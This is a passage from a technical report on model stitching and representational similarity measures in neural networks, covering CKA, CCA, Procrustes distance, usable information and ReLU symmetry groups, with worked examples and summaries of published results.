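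A trainable stitcher might learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained network with random weights as the source. The penalty was high at later layers, which suggests that the stitcher was not learning the task by itself there. It was low at early layers, so a low penalty near the input is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that a source layer could replace any receiver layer at an earlier relative depth, which is another reason for caution.

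The head has to stay frozen because when Bansal and colleagues retrained the upper layers instead of fitting a stitcher, they could no longer use the result to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

### Larger vision models and language models

These early experiments used networks small by current standards, and mostly trained and tested each pair on the same dataset. Task loss matching is less reliable in large models trained on different data. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stitched DINOv2, trained on images alone, into SigLIP 2, trained on images and text. Both models have 24 layers, and the task was classifying satellite images.

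Stitching after layer 2 with task loss alone gave 25.1% accuracy, while a linear classifier trained on the final features of the intact models reached 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2. Mai and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the long chain of frozen layers between the loss and the stitcher, which makes the gradient a poor training signal. With direct matching, the problem was instead that the frozen layers amplified small errors at the stitch.

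Training the stitcher first to reproduce the receiver's final features, and only then on the task, raised accuracy at layer 2 to 51.7%, and at layer 22 from 68.6% to 71.8%. The source, receiver and stitching family stayed the same, so more than half of the apparent incompatibility at layer 2 came from the fitting method.

The stitcher in these results was a two-layer perceptron. An affine stitcher trained in the same two steps reached 26.1% at layer 2 but 69.6% at layer 22. A still more flexible stitcher, which retrained part of a transformer layer, did worse than the perceptron at both positions. Adding maps to a family cannot raise the lowest possible penalty, but it can raise the penalty that training reaches.

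Neither model had been trained on satellite images, so the stitcher could also improve the score by adapting the features to the new task. Mai and colleagues controlled for this by inserting the same kind of stitcher into each model on its own. At layer 14, these controls reached 59.7% and 62.0%, while the stitched model reached 68.0%, so the gain came partly from combining the two models.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger language models of the same family. They stitched the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every transformer layer reads and adds to. They used direct matching, with an extra term that encouraged the maps in the two directions to undo each other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

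| Models | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

None of the six hybrids beat the smaller model of its pair. Chen and colleagues regard the hybrids' losses as close enough to support a weak form of shared representation, but the penalties range from 0.21 for stitching Gemma 9B into 2B to 0.92 for 2B into 9B. Task loss matching might lower these penalties, so they are upper bounds on the lowest penalties affine maps can achieve.

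Chen and colleagues still found the maps useful for transferring sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable features, from a small model to a larger one. Starting from the transferred autoencoder cut the computation needed to train a good one for the larger model by 30% to 50%.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) tested affine maps between independently trained language models and found that the maps preserved performance only in the last one or two layers. Transfer worked better from stronger models to weaker ones, and depended on whether the models had compatible tokenizers. The paper concludes that the models have similar output spaces, which is not evidence that they reason alike.

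Engineers now also use stitching to build systems. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) connects an updated perception module to an existing driving policy and trains its convolutional stitcher on a weighted sum of the task loss and the direct matching error. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) joins networks trained on separate datasets, and *KLAS* (2026) uses similarity scores to choose where to stitch. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) fits orthogonal stitchers without using pairs of activations known to belong to the same image. Its accuracy was often similar to that of a Procrustes fit with 1,024 such pairs.

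## When a similarity score and a stitcher must agree

A perfect similarity score guarantees a successful stitch if the stitching family contains every transformation that the measure ignores. Let $X$ hold the source's activations on a set of inputs and $Y$ the receiver's activations on the same inputs. Let $G$ be the group of transformations that the measure ignores, and $S$ the stitching family. The argument has three steps:

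1. A perfect score means that $Y=XT$ for some $T$ in $G$. Williams and colleagues proved this for every generalized shape metric, where a perfect score is a distance of zero and $X$ and $Y$ are the matrices after preprocessing.
2. If $S$ contains $G$, then $T$ is one of the available stitchers.
3. With $T$ as the stitcher, the head receives exactly the activations it receives in the intact receiver, so the stitched network gives the receiver's output on every one of these inputs.

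The lowest stitching penalty on these inputs is therefore zero, or negative if another map in $S$ does better. Stitching works in the other direction too, because a group that contains $T$ also contains $T^{-1}$, which turns $Y$ into $X$.

The stitching family must contain every transformation the measure ignores, including shifts and changes of scale. A linear CKA of 1 means that $Y=cXQ+b$ for some orthogonal map $Q$, positive number $c$ and shift $b$, so a stitcher that can only rotate may fail on such a pair. The table applies this argument to layers of equal width.

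| Perfect score on | Guarantees a permutation stitch | Guarantees a stitch with an orthogonal map, scaling and shift | Guarantees an affine stitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation matching distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA or Procrustes cosine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean CCA | No | No | Yes |
| SVCCA | No | No | No |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | No | No | No |

If the layers differ in width, a mean CCA of 1 guarantees an affine stitch only from the wider layer into the narrower one. Every unit of the narrower layer is then a weighted sum of the wider layer's units plus a constant, but the wider layer may contain information that can't be recovered this way from the narrower one.

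A perfect SVCCA or Spearman RSA score doesn't guarantee that stitching will work, because either score can be perfect when no affine map takes one layer exactly to the other. SVCCA discards directions with little variance, and the head may need one of them. The two single-unit networks from earlier, with activations 0, 1, 3 and 0, 1, 10, have a Spearman RSA of 1, but the best-fitting affine map sends 0, 1, 3 to −1, 2.5, 9.5. If the head outputs its input unchanged, all three outputs are wrong.

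The guarantee covers only the inputs used to compute the score. With 500 photographs and layers of 512 units, mean CCA is 1 even if one layer contains random numbers. A linear stitcher with 512 × 512 weights can also map the 500 rows of one layer's activation matrix exactly to those of the other. The score and the stitcher agree, but neither result shows how the layers relate on other photographs.

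If $S$ does not contain $G$, a perfect score does not guarantee that stitching will work. Take the four-input matrix $X$ as the source and its rotated copy as the receiver, so that CKA is 1. Suppose the receiver's head outputs 1 when both units exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With the receiver's own activations, it outputs 1 only for the first input, where they are (0.71, 0.71). Every row of $X$ contains a zero, and still does after the units are reordered or rescaled, so no permutation stitcher can make the head output 1. An orthogonal stitcher can rotate $X$ by 45 degrees, and the head then works as before.

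### The stretched copy as receiver

Now let the stretched copy be the receiver, with activations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its mean CCA with $X$ is 1 and its linear CKA with $X$ is 0.78. Suppose its head fires when either unit exceeds 2, which happens only on the first input.

A linear stitcher that triples the first unit reproduces the receiver exactly, as the CCA score guarantees. Without a bias, no orthogonal map with isotropic scaling can do so. Any such map sends the first two inputs to $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ for some $u$ and $v$, and the other two to $(-v,u)$ and $(v,-u)$ in some order. The largest coordinate among the four points is the larger of $|u|$ and $|v|$, and it appears in one of the first two points and one of the last two. If the head fires on the first input, it therefore also fires on the third or fourth. The best such stitcher gives the right output on three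 of the four inputs.

This failure depends on the missing bias. If the stitcher leaves $X$ as it is and adds 1.5 to the first unit, the points become (2.5, 0), (0.5, 0), (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1), and the head fires only on the first. CKA ignores shifts, so the family of stitchers that matches it includes a bias. A stitcher from that family therefore succeeds here, although CKA is well below 1. A CKA below 1 rules out an exact match between the activations, but a stitcher can still match them well enough for this head.

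For a slightly different head, the matching family fails as well. Suppose the head fires when either unit is above 2 or below −2, so that the receiver fires on the first two inputs. With a shift $(b_1,b_2)$, the stitched points are

$$(b_1,b_2)\pm(u,v)\quad\text{and}\quad(b_1,b_2)\pm(-v,u).$$

The head does not fire on the last two inputs only if $|b_1|+|v|\le2$ and $|b_2|+|u|\le2$. The first unit can make the head fire on one of the first two inputs only if $|b_1|+|u|>2$, and since $|b_2|+|u|\le2$, this requires $|b_1|>|b_2|$. The second unit can make it fire on one of them only if $|b_2|+|v|>2$, and since $|b_1|+|v|\le2$, this requires $|b_2|>|b_1|$. These requirements cannot both hold, so a single unit would have to make the head fire on both of the first two inputs. For the first unit, $b_1+u$ and $b_1-u$ would both have to lie outside the range from −2 to 2, which is impossible because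 neither $|b_1|$ nor $|u|$ exceeds 2. The same argument applies to the second unit, with $b_2$ and $v$.

The table gives the number of inputs, out of four, on which the best stitcher in each family produces the receiver's output.

| Stitching family | Head fires above 2 | Head fires above 2 or below −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal with isotropic scaling | 3 | 2 |
| Orthogonal with isotropic scaling and shift | 4 | 3 |
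| Permutation with a positive factor for each unit | 4 | 4 |
| Linear | 4 | 4 |

The third family matches correlation matching, which also gives this pair a score of 1.

### Why a good stitch does not require a high score

Stitching can succeed when the score is low, because the receiver's head may not depend on every direction that affects the score. Suppose the half-match is the source and $X$ is the receiver, with a head that fires when the first unit exceeds 0.5. Both representations have the same first unit, so the stitched network works even with the identity as its stitcher. But mean CCA is 0.5 and CKA is 0.32, because both measures also depend on the second units, which are unrelated. Making the half-match's second unit ten times as large lowers CKA to 0.004 but doesn't change the stitched network's outputs.

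Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the hidden representation can vary without changing the function in linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes $W_2W_1x$, so $W_2$ can cancel any invertible linear map of the hidden activations $W_1x$. They derived a formula for all the weights that solve a given task with the lowest possible error, and it leaves the hidden activations almost arbitrary. For a task that links items to their positions in a hierarchy, they found a solution in which the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant and the similarities between those activations are unrelated to the hierarchy.

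Despite this freedom, a linear map can stitch any two of these solutions together perfectly on the training inputs. Let $W_2^A$ and $W_2^B$ be the output weights of the source and the receiver. The stitcher

$$s=(W_2^B)^{+}\,W_2^A$$

first computes the source's outputs and then finds hidden activations from which the receiver's head produces the same outputs. The elephant-shaped network stitches to one whose activations follow the hierarchy, whatever their CKA.

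Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved more generally that if both heads are linear, the lowest loss of the stitched network equals the loss of the source network. A linear stitcher followed by a linear head is another linear head, and it can match the source's head as long as the receiver's head can produce every output. In many classifiers, only one linear layer follows the last hidden layer, so affine stitching at that layer mostly tests whether the source's features are good for the task and hardly tests whether they resemble the receiver's.

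The freedom disappears under some conditions. Braun and colleagues showed that solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same hidden activations, apart from a rotation or reflection, so CKA between two such networks is 1 and an orthogonal stitcher works. Weight decay, a common training penalty, favours such solutions. Braun and colleagues also found that networks robust to noise in their weights must use representations that the task determines, whereas robustness to input noise and good performance on new data do not require this. They saw the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks.

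Networks can also compute different functions while their representations agree. If two networks have the same $W_1$ but different $W_2$, every similarity measure gives their hidden layers a perfect score, though their outputs differ. The containment argument still holds for them, and it shows that the stitched network behaves like the receiver, whatever the source's own head does with the same activations.

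### From alignment error to output error

Two real layers almost never match exactly, so the stitcher leaves some alignment error. How much this error changes the output depends on the sensitivity of the head. Suppose there is a number $\kappa$, called a Lipschitz constant, such that

$$\lVert h_B(z)-h_B(z')\rVert\le\kappa\,\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

for all activations $z$ and $z'$. Moving the activations by a distance of 1 then moves the output by at most $\kappa$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square distance between the stitched activations and the receiver's. The root-mean-square change in the output is at most $\kappa\varepsilon$.

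Insulla and colleagues turned this into a bound on the loss, with mean squared error as the loss $L$. Their inequality is equivalent to

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{stitched}}}\le\sqrt{L_{\text{receiver}}}+\kappa\varepsilon.$$

For example, if the receiver's loss is 0.04, $\kappa$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the square root of the stitched network's loss is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so its loss is at most 0.09. They proved the bound for linear stitchers and noted that it also holds for other families, with $\varepsilon$ as the smallest alignment error the family allows.

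Several similarity measures determine this smallest error. Let $n$ be the number of inputs and $v$ the receiver's total variance, summed over units.

| Stitching family | Measure | Smallest $\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Permutation matching distance $d_P$ | $d_P^2/n$ |
| Orthogonal with shift | Procrustes distance $d$ | $d^2/n$ |
| Orthogonal with scaling and shift | Procrustes cosine $\cos\theta$ | $v(1-\cos^2\theta)$ |
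| Affine | Regression $R^2$ of the receiver on the source | $v(1-R^2)$ |

The last two rows also require the receiver's variance, because $\cos\theta$ and $R^2$ are fractions, while the head's output depends on the absolute size of the activations.

For a classifier, the same reasoning applies to each input separately. Suppose that on a given input, the receiver's score for the winning class exceeds the runner-up's by a margin $\gamma$. If the alignment error on that input is less than $\gamma/(\sqrt2\,\kappa)$, the stitched network predicts the same class. A small average error doesn't guarantee this for every input, because a few inputs may have large errors.

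The bound is often too loose to guarantee that a stitch will work. The threshold heads in the four-input example jump from 0 to 1, so they have no finite $\kappa$. Heads made of linear layers and ReLUs have a finite $\kappa$, which is usually estimated by multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the estimate is 1,024. The estimate also assumes that the alignment error points in the direction to which the head is most sensitive, but in practice much of the error may lie in directions the head ignores. So although a small $\kappa\varepsilon$ guarantees a good stitch, a stitch may also be good when $\kappa\varepsilon$ is large.

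### Why CKA gives no such bound

The proof by Insulla and colleagues uses the error left after linear regression of the receiver's activations on the source's. They describe their theorem as a bound in terms of kernel alignment, the type of measure that includes CKA, but CKA does not determine this error, even when combined with the receiver's variance.

Suppose each of two layers has one unit with variance 100 and 100 units with variance 1, all uncorrelated within the layer. The large unit is the same in both layers, and the small units of one layer are unrelated to those of the other. CKA squares the variances, so the large unit contributes 10,000 and the small ones contribute 100 in total. CKA is therefore 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. But the small units hold half of the receiver's variance, and no linear map can recover any of it from the source, so a head that relies on the small units would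 fail completely. The Procrustes cosine is only 0.5, which reveals the mismatch.

CKA can also be low when an affine stitcher has no alignment error. For example, CKA is 0.20 between the layer of 100 units and its copy with one enlarged unit.

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, derived limits on how far CKA and the Procrustes cosine can diverge:

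$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_Xr_Y}}\le\cos^2\theta\le\min(r_X,r_Y)\,\mathrm{CKA}.$$

Here $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the numbers of linearly independent directions in the two layers. If both layers have 64 such directions and CKA is 0.9, the inequality guarantees only that the Procrustes cosine is at least 0.12. The true limits are tighter when CKA is very close to 1, since a CKA of 1 forces the cosine to be 1. Still, when Harvey and colleagues compared the two scores on random matrices, one score was sometimes two or three times the other.

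A later paper explains what a high CKA does guarantee. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, considered linear readouts trained on each layer to predict the same target, which is one number per input. With a penalty on large weights, the best readout of a target $z$ from $X$ is proportional to $XX^{\top}z$, and the best readout from $Y$ is proportional to $YY^{\top}z$. If the entries of $z$ are random, uncorrelated and of equal variance, the average agreement between the two readouts is proportional to

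$$\mathbb E\,\langle XX^{\top}z,\;YY^{\top}z\rangle=\langle XX^{\top},YY^{\top}\rangle.$$

After normalization, this is CKA. If we penalize the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same calculation gives the average squared canonical correlation.

CKA is thus an average over all possible targets, while a stitched network depends on one head. In the example with 100 small units, the weight penalty makes readouts rely mostly on the large unit, so most pairs of readouts agree, and the average stays high even if a head that depends on the small units fails. Harvey and colleagues also showed how to compute the agreement for the best and worst targets, which can be more informative if the head is unknown.

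They also compared these readouts with Procrustes distance. After suitable rescaling, a small Procrustes distance implies that the readouts from the two layers are close on average. Close readouts imply a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two tables of similarities is concentrated in a few directions. A difference spread thinly over many directions can add up to a large Procrustes distance even though it barely affects the average readout.

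*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance that bounds how much predictions from two layers can differ on every target, not just the average one. The predictions come from ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights) trained on each layer. For every target whose mean square is at most 1, the root-mean-square difference between the two predictions is at most the GULP distance. With any positive $\lambda$, the distance between two normalized layers is zero exactly when an orthogonal map relates them. With $\lambda=0$, the distance becomes a form of CCA.

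Even this guarantee does not apply directly to stitching. It compares two new linear readouts, each trained on its own layer, whereas a stitched network uses a frozen head that is usually nonlinear and was trained only on the receiver's activations.

### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega express both kinds of similarity through usable information, a concept that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Ordinary mutual information measures everything that the activations reveal about a label, however hard it is to extract. Usable information measures only what a chosen set of predictors can extract. This set is the predictive family $\mathcal V$. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid Z)$ be the lowest cross-entropy with which a predictor in $\mathcal V$ can predict the label $C$ from the activations $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid\varnothing)$ the lowest it can reach without seeing them. Then

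$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to C)=H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid Z).$$

Suppose a layer has two units, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the label is "same" if the units are equal and "different" otherwise. The activations determine the label, but no linear classifier can do better than assigning each label a probability of 50%, so the linearly usable information is zero. A small nonlinear network can separate the two classes, so the information usable by such networks is $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

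Conditional usable information measures what one layer adds to another. For source activations $Z_A$ and receiver activations $Z_B$, it is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_B\to C\mid Z_A)=H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid Z_A)-H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid Z_A,Z_B).$$

The stitching penalty, with negative values set to zero, equals a quantity of this kind. In Almudévar and Ortega's proof, the family $\mathcal V$ contains the receiver's head, which reads $Z_B$, and the head preceded by each possible stitcher, which reads $Z_A$. With $Z_A$ alone, the lowest cross-entropy is $a$, that of the best stitched network. With both layers available, the lowest is $\min(a,b)$, where $b$ is the intact receiver's cross-entropy. The difference is $a-\min(a,b)=\max(0,\,a-b)$, and $a-b$ is the stitching penalty.

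This result follows almost directly from the choice of $\mathcal V$, which contains no predictor that can combine the two layers. It gives the penalty an interpretation but does not help predict its size.

The paper also states that, with a stitcher of unlimited power and an optimal head, a perfect stitch from the source to the receiver is possible if and only if the source's activations contain all the information about the label that the receiver's contain. The "if" part is sound, but the "only if" part fails in some cases. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each network receives its own cue, which indicates the right class 90% of the time, with errors independent of the other cue's. Either cue can replace the other with no loss in accuracy or cross-entropy, so the identity is a perfect stitcher in both directions, even though the networks make their mistakes on different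 inputs. Yet when one cue is known, the other still adds 0.21 bits of information about the class.

Almudévar and Ortega define functional similarity as zero conditional information in both directions, so a successful stitch in one direction does not establish it. They divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's in each direction and take the lower ratio as their symmetric score. The containment argument covers both directions only because the maps in a group have inverses.

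For representational similarity, they ask how well maps in $\mathcal V$ can reconstruct one layer from the other:

$$R_{\mathcal V}(A\to B)=1-\frac{\min_{\psi\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\,\lVert Z_B-\psi(Z_A)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_B)}.$$

The final score is again the lower of the scores in the two directions. With affine maps, $R_{\mathcal V}$ is the regression $R^2$. With orthogonal maps and scaling, $R_{\mathcal V}$ is the squared Procrustes cosine when the layers have equal width.

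Enlarging the family of maps can never make this score worse, and the same is true of the stitching penalty. Reconstructing the stretched copy from $X$ gives a score of 0.6 with orthogonal maps, 0.8 with orthogonal maps and scaling, and 1 with affine maps. In the reverse direction, orthogonal maps score −1 because a rotation cannot shrink the stretched copy. Almudévar and Ortega found the same ordering of the three families for every pair of layers they tested.

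They also proved that if maps in $\mathcal V$ can reconstruct each layer exactly from the other, the layers are functionally similar for every task in which the input determines the label. This is the containment argument again, with both the exact maps and the stitchers drawn from $\mathcal V$. The proof requires that composing two maps in $\mathcal V$ gives another map in $\mathcal V$.

### What the 12,459 layer pairs show

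Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, trained on six datasets ranging from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet. Five of the architectures were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of fully connected layers, and nine were convolutional. They compared networks only within each of these two types. The stitchers were linear layers for the MLPs and 1×1 convolutions for the convolutional networks. A penalty during training kept the "orthogonal" stitchers approximately orthogonal.

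| Networks | Model pairs | Layer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 125 | 2,205 |
| Small convolutional networks | 180 | 8,405 |
| ImageNet ResNets | 9 | 1,849 |
| Total | 314 | 12,459 |

One experiment compared three standard measures with the reconstruction score for orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling. The squared correlation with that score was 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega attribute SVCCA's lower value to its hard cutoff, which discards information that the reconstruction map can use.

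These correlations are with the reconstruction score, not with the accuracy of stitched networks. For layers of equal width, that score is the squared Procrustes cosine, so the result for CKA mainly shows that CKA and Procrustes rank these layers similarly. The two measures share an invariance class, but the layers with 100 small units show that this does not guarantee similar rankings, so the high correlation is an empirical finding about these networks.

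The correlations also come from MLPs alone. Almudévar and Ortega left out the convolutional networks because the standard measures treat every position as a separate unit and a 1×1 stitcher does not. The 2,205 pairs include each layer paired with itself and every other pair in both orders, since the five MLPs have 21 layers in total and 2,205 is five datasets times $21^2$. Only 1,050 are distinct pairs of different layers, and they come from 25 networks. The total of 58 models corresponds to one network per architecture and dataset, so the experiment did not compare separately trained copies of the same architecture, the most common comparison in earlier stitching studies.

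In a separate experiment, Almudévar and Ortega counted a stitch as successful if the stitched network kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. For all three families of maps, the proportion of successful pairs approached 100% as the reconstruction score approached 1. Many pairs with low reconstruction scores also succeeded. Both findings fit the theory. A small alignment error limits the change in the output, but a head that needs only part of the activations can still work despite a large error.

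The two experiments together don't show that high CKA predicts stitched accuracy. Even with a squared correlation of 0.937, individual pairs can have a high CKA and a mediocre reconstruction score, and the reconstruction score guarantees a good stitch only when it is near 1. A direct test would compare CKA with the accuracy of the stitched networks.

Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge several limits. Their proofs assume that a network always gives the same activations for the same input and that the family of maps is closed under composition. The researcher must choose the family, and a trained stitcher's results depend on its capacity, the success threshold and optimization noise. In their abstract, the authors describe CKA and RSA as estimators of usable information, but in their discussion they call them empirical proxies, and they give no proof that either measure estimates this information.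 They tested only supervised image classifiers, none of which were transformers.

CKA did much worse in a related test on transformers. *KLAS* used several measures to choose where to join a small and a large Swin transformer, a type of image classifier, and CKA recovered only 5.5% of a set of joins known to work well. However, *KLAS* fine-tuned the networks after joining them, so this result does not show how CKA relates to stitching with frozen networks.

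## Which transformations a network's architecture permits

So far, the researcher has chosen which transformations to ignore. A less arbitrary choice, based on the network's architecture, is to ignore the transformations of a layer's activations that some weight changes can produce and others can undo, leaving the network's function the same.

The weights above a layer can cancel any invertible linear map of its activations, but the architecture permits the map only if the layers below can produce the transformed activations. In this report's first example, a quarter turn took the cat's activations from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). If these are the outputs of ReLU units, no weights below could produce the turned version, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

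### The intertwiner group

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the permitted maps for several nonlinearities. Let $\sigma$ be a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, and write the activations as a column $x$. The intertwiner group of $\sigma$ contains every invertible matrix $A$ for which some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

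$$\sigma(Ax)=B\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

In other words, applying $A$ before the nonlinearity has the same effect as applying $B$ after it. Suppose a layer computes $\sigma(Wx+b)$ and the next layer multiplies the result by $V$. If we replace $W$ with $AW$, $b$ with $Ab$ and $V$ with $VB^{-1}$, the next layer receives

$$VB^{-1}\sigma(AWx+Ab)=VB^{-1}B\,\sigma(Wx+b)=V\sigma(Wx+b).$$

The network computes the same function as before, but the layer's activations are now multiplied by $B$.

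If a layer has no nonlinearity, any invertible $A$ works, with $B=A$. A nonlinearity prevents units from mixing. To see why, differentiate the $i$-th entry of $\sigma(Ax)=B\sigma(x)$ with respect to $x_j$:

$$\sigma'\big((Ax)_i\big)\,a_{ij}=b_{ij}\,\sigma'(x_j).$$

Suppose row $i$ of $A$ has two nonzero entries, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ik}$. Fix $x_j$ at a value where $\sigma'(x_j)$ is not zero, and vary $x_k$. The right-hand side stays constant, but the left-hand side changes because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, so $\sigma'$ is not constant. Each row of $A$ can therefore have only one nonzero entry. Since $A$ is invertible, these entries lie in different columns, so $A$ reorders the units and rescales each one.

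We still need to find which multipliers $\lambda$ satisfy $\sigma(\lambda x)=\mu\,\sigma(x)$ for some constant $\mu$. For ReLU, every positive $\lambda$ works, with $\mu=\lambda$. A negative $\lambda$ fails because $\sigma(\lambda x)$ is positive for inputs where $\sigma(x)$ is zero. For the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, only $\lambda=1$ works.

| Nonlinearity | Permitted maps before it | Corresponding maps after it |
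|---|---|---|
| None | All invertible linear maps | The same map |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations with a positive factor for each unit | The same map |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Permutations | The same map |
| Squaring | Permutations with a nonzero factor for each unit | The same permutation, with squared factors |

(If $B$ may also add a constant, the sigmoid permits sign changes too, because $\sigma(-x)=1-\sigma(x)$.)

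An example with two ReLU units shows why a rotation before ReLU cannot be replaced by a matrix $B$ after it. A quarter turn takes $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$. If the units receive (0, −1), ReLU outputs (0, 0). If we apply the quarter turn first, the units receive (1, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. $B$ would therefore have to send (0, 0) to (1, 0), but every matrix sends (0, 0) to itself. Any other rotation of the plane fails in the same way, because it gives a positive coordinate to some point that had none.

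Godfrey and colleagues checked this in a small convolutional network with about 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied one layer's weights by a random member of the ReLU group or by a random orthogonal matrix. They then froze that layer and everything below it, and retrained the layers above for 50 epochs. The network recovered significantly more accuracy with the ReLU-group matrix than with the orthogonal one.

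### Stitching by reordering and rescaling channels

Godfrey and colleagues also proved that if two networks differ only by maps from these groups, stitching them with the right $B$ gives a network that computes exactly the same function as the originals. This extends the containment argument from the previous section from the recorded inputs to every possible input.

The theorem doesn't show that separately trained networks differ only in this way. To test whether they do, Godfrey and colleagues stitched pairs of Myrtle CNNs, five-layer convolutional networks without residual connections. The networks had different random starting weights and reached about 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One type of stitcher could only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. Gradient descent cannot search over permutations directly, so the team trained a matrix of non-negative weights whose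 rows and columns each added up to one, then rounded it to the nearest permutation.

These restricted stitchers came within 10 percentage points of the original accuracy at all but one ReLU layer, while unrestricted 1×1 convolutions nearly matched it. Permutations and scaling therefore account for much of the difference between two training runs, but not all of it. This fits Csiszárik and colleagues' finding that units do not usually match one to one.

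The restricted stitchers also beat low-rank ones, which have more adjustable parameters. For 512 channels, a rank-one map has 1,023 degrees of freedom, while the restricted family has 512, one scale factor per channel. However, this count leaves out the choice among 512! channel orderings, and a rank-one map discards all but one direction.

### Similarity measures for ReLU layers

A similarity measure for ReLU layers should ignore the same maps. Godfrey and colleagues proposed two. The first, ReLU-Procrustes, divides each channel by its length and then finds the best one-to-one pairing of channels. If $\delta$ is the distance that remains and $p$ the number of channels, the score is

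$$1-\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt p}=1-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar c}{2}},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine between paired channels. The right-hand form follows from $\delta^2=2p(1-\bar c)$ and makes the scores easier to interpret. If the paired channels have an average cosine of zero, the score is 0.29, not 0.

The table gives the scores for pairs of Myrtle CNNs at their four ReLU layers, with the average cosines that the formula implies.

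| Layer | ReLU-Procrustes | Implied average cosine | Orthogonal Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.645 | 0.75 | 0.810 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.54 | 0.662 |
| 10 | 0.447 | 0.39 | 0.530 |
| 14 | 0.483 | 0.47 | 0.601 |

The orthogonal scores are higher because orthogonal maps include every permutation. Both scores fall until layer 10 and then rise at layer 14. The stitching penalties match this pattern, growing until the third ReLU layer and shrinking at the last. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only four layers of one architecture.

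The second measure is a version of CKA. ReLU-CKA first centres each unit and divides it by its length, then replaces the dot product in linear CKA, $\sum_k x_k x'_k$, with its largest single term:

$$K(x,x')=\max_k\, x_k x'_k.$$

Reordering the units does not change the largest term in a dot product, but a rotation can. For example, the dot product of the point (1, 0) with itself is 1, and its largest term is also 1. Rotating the point by 45 degrees moves it to about (0.71, 0.71). Its dot product with itself is still 1, but both terms are now 0.5.

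For the four-input matrix $X$ from earlier, with the similarity table centred in the same way, ReLU-CKA gives 0.33 for the rotated copy and 1 for the stretched copy. Linear CKA gave 1 and 0.78. A ReLU layer permits the stretch but not the rotation, so the ReLU-CKA scores are the appropriate ones for such a layer.

In trained networks, the two versions show broadly the same patterns, with layers at the same depth most alike. Scores from the ReLU version fall more steeply with depth. Godfrey and colleagues suspected that the larger number of channels in later layers caused this, but the fall persisted when they gave every layer 512 channels. They suggest that later layers may represent more features than they have units, by spreading each feature over several units. If each training run spreads the features differently, reordering and rescaling cannot align the units.

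### Residual connections

The theorem fails for networks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block has input $x$ and output $g(x)$, the sum is $x+g(x)$. Transforming $x$ by $A_1$ and $g(x)$ by $A_2$ changes the sum to $A_1x+A_2g(x)$. In general, this is a transformed version of $x+g(x)$ only if $A_1=A_2$. All layers joined by a chain of residual connections must therefore share one transformation.

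Stitching inside a block runs into a further problem. Suppose two networks are identical except that the receiver's residual activations are $A$ times the source's. A stitcher inside the block can convert the activity passing through $g$, but the residual connection carries $x$ around the stitcher unchanged. The receiver's upper layers then get

$$x+A\,g(x)\quad\text{instead of}\quad A\big(x+g(x)\big).$$

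A more flexible stitcher does not help, because part of the source's activity never passes through it. The containment argument therefore holds only if all the information flows through the stitching point. Inside a residual block, some of it bypasses that point, so a perfect similarity score does not guarantee a successful stitch.

Godfrey and colleagues saw this effect in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Penalties were generally higher inside blocks than between them, even for unrestricted 1×1 convolutions. In ResNet-20, the ReLU-group stitchers beat rank-one stitchers between blocks, but inside blocks they did worse than every other family of stitchers. At one layer inside a block of ResNet-18, the stitched networks performed no better than chance, a result Godfrey and colleagues could not fully explain.

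### Rotations in transformers

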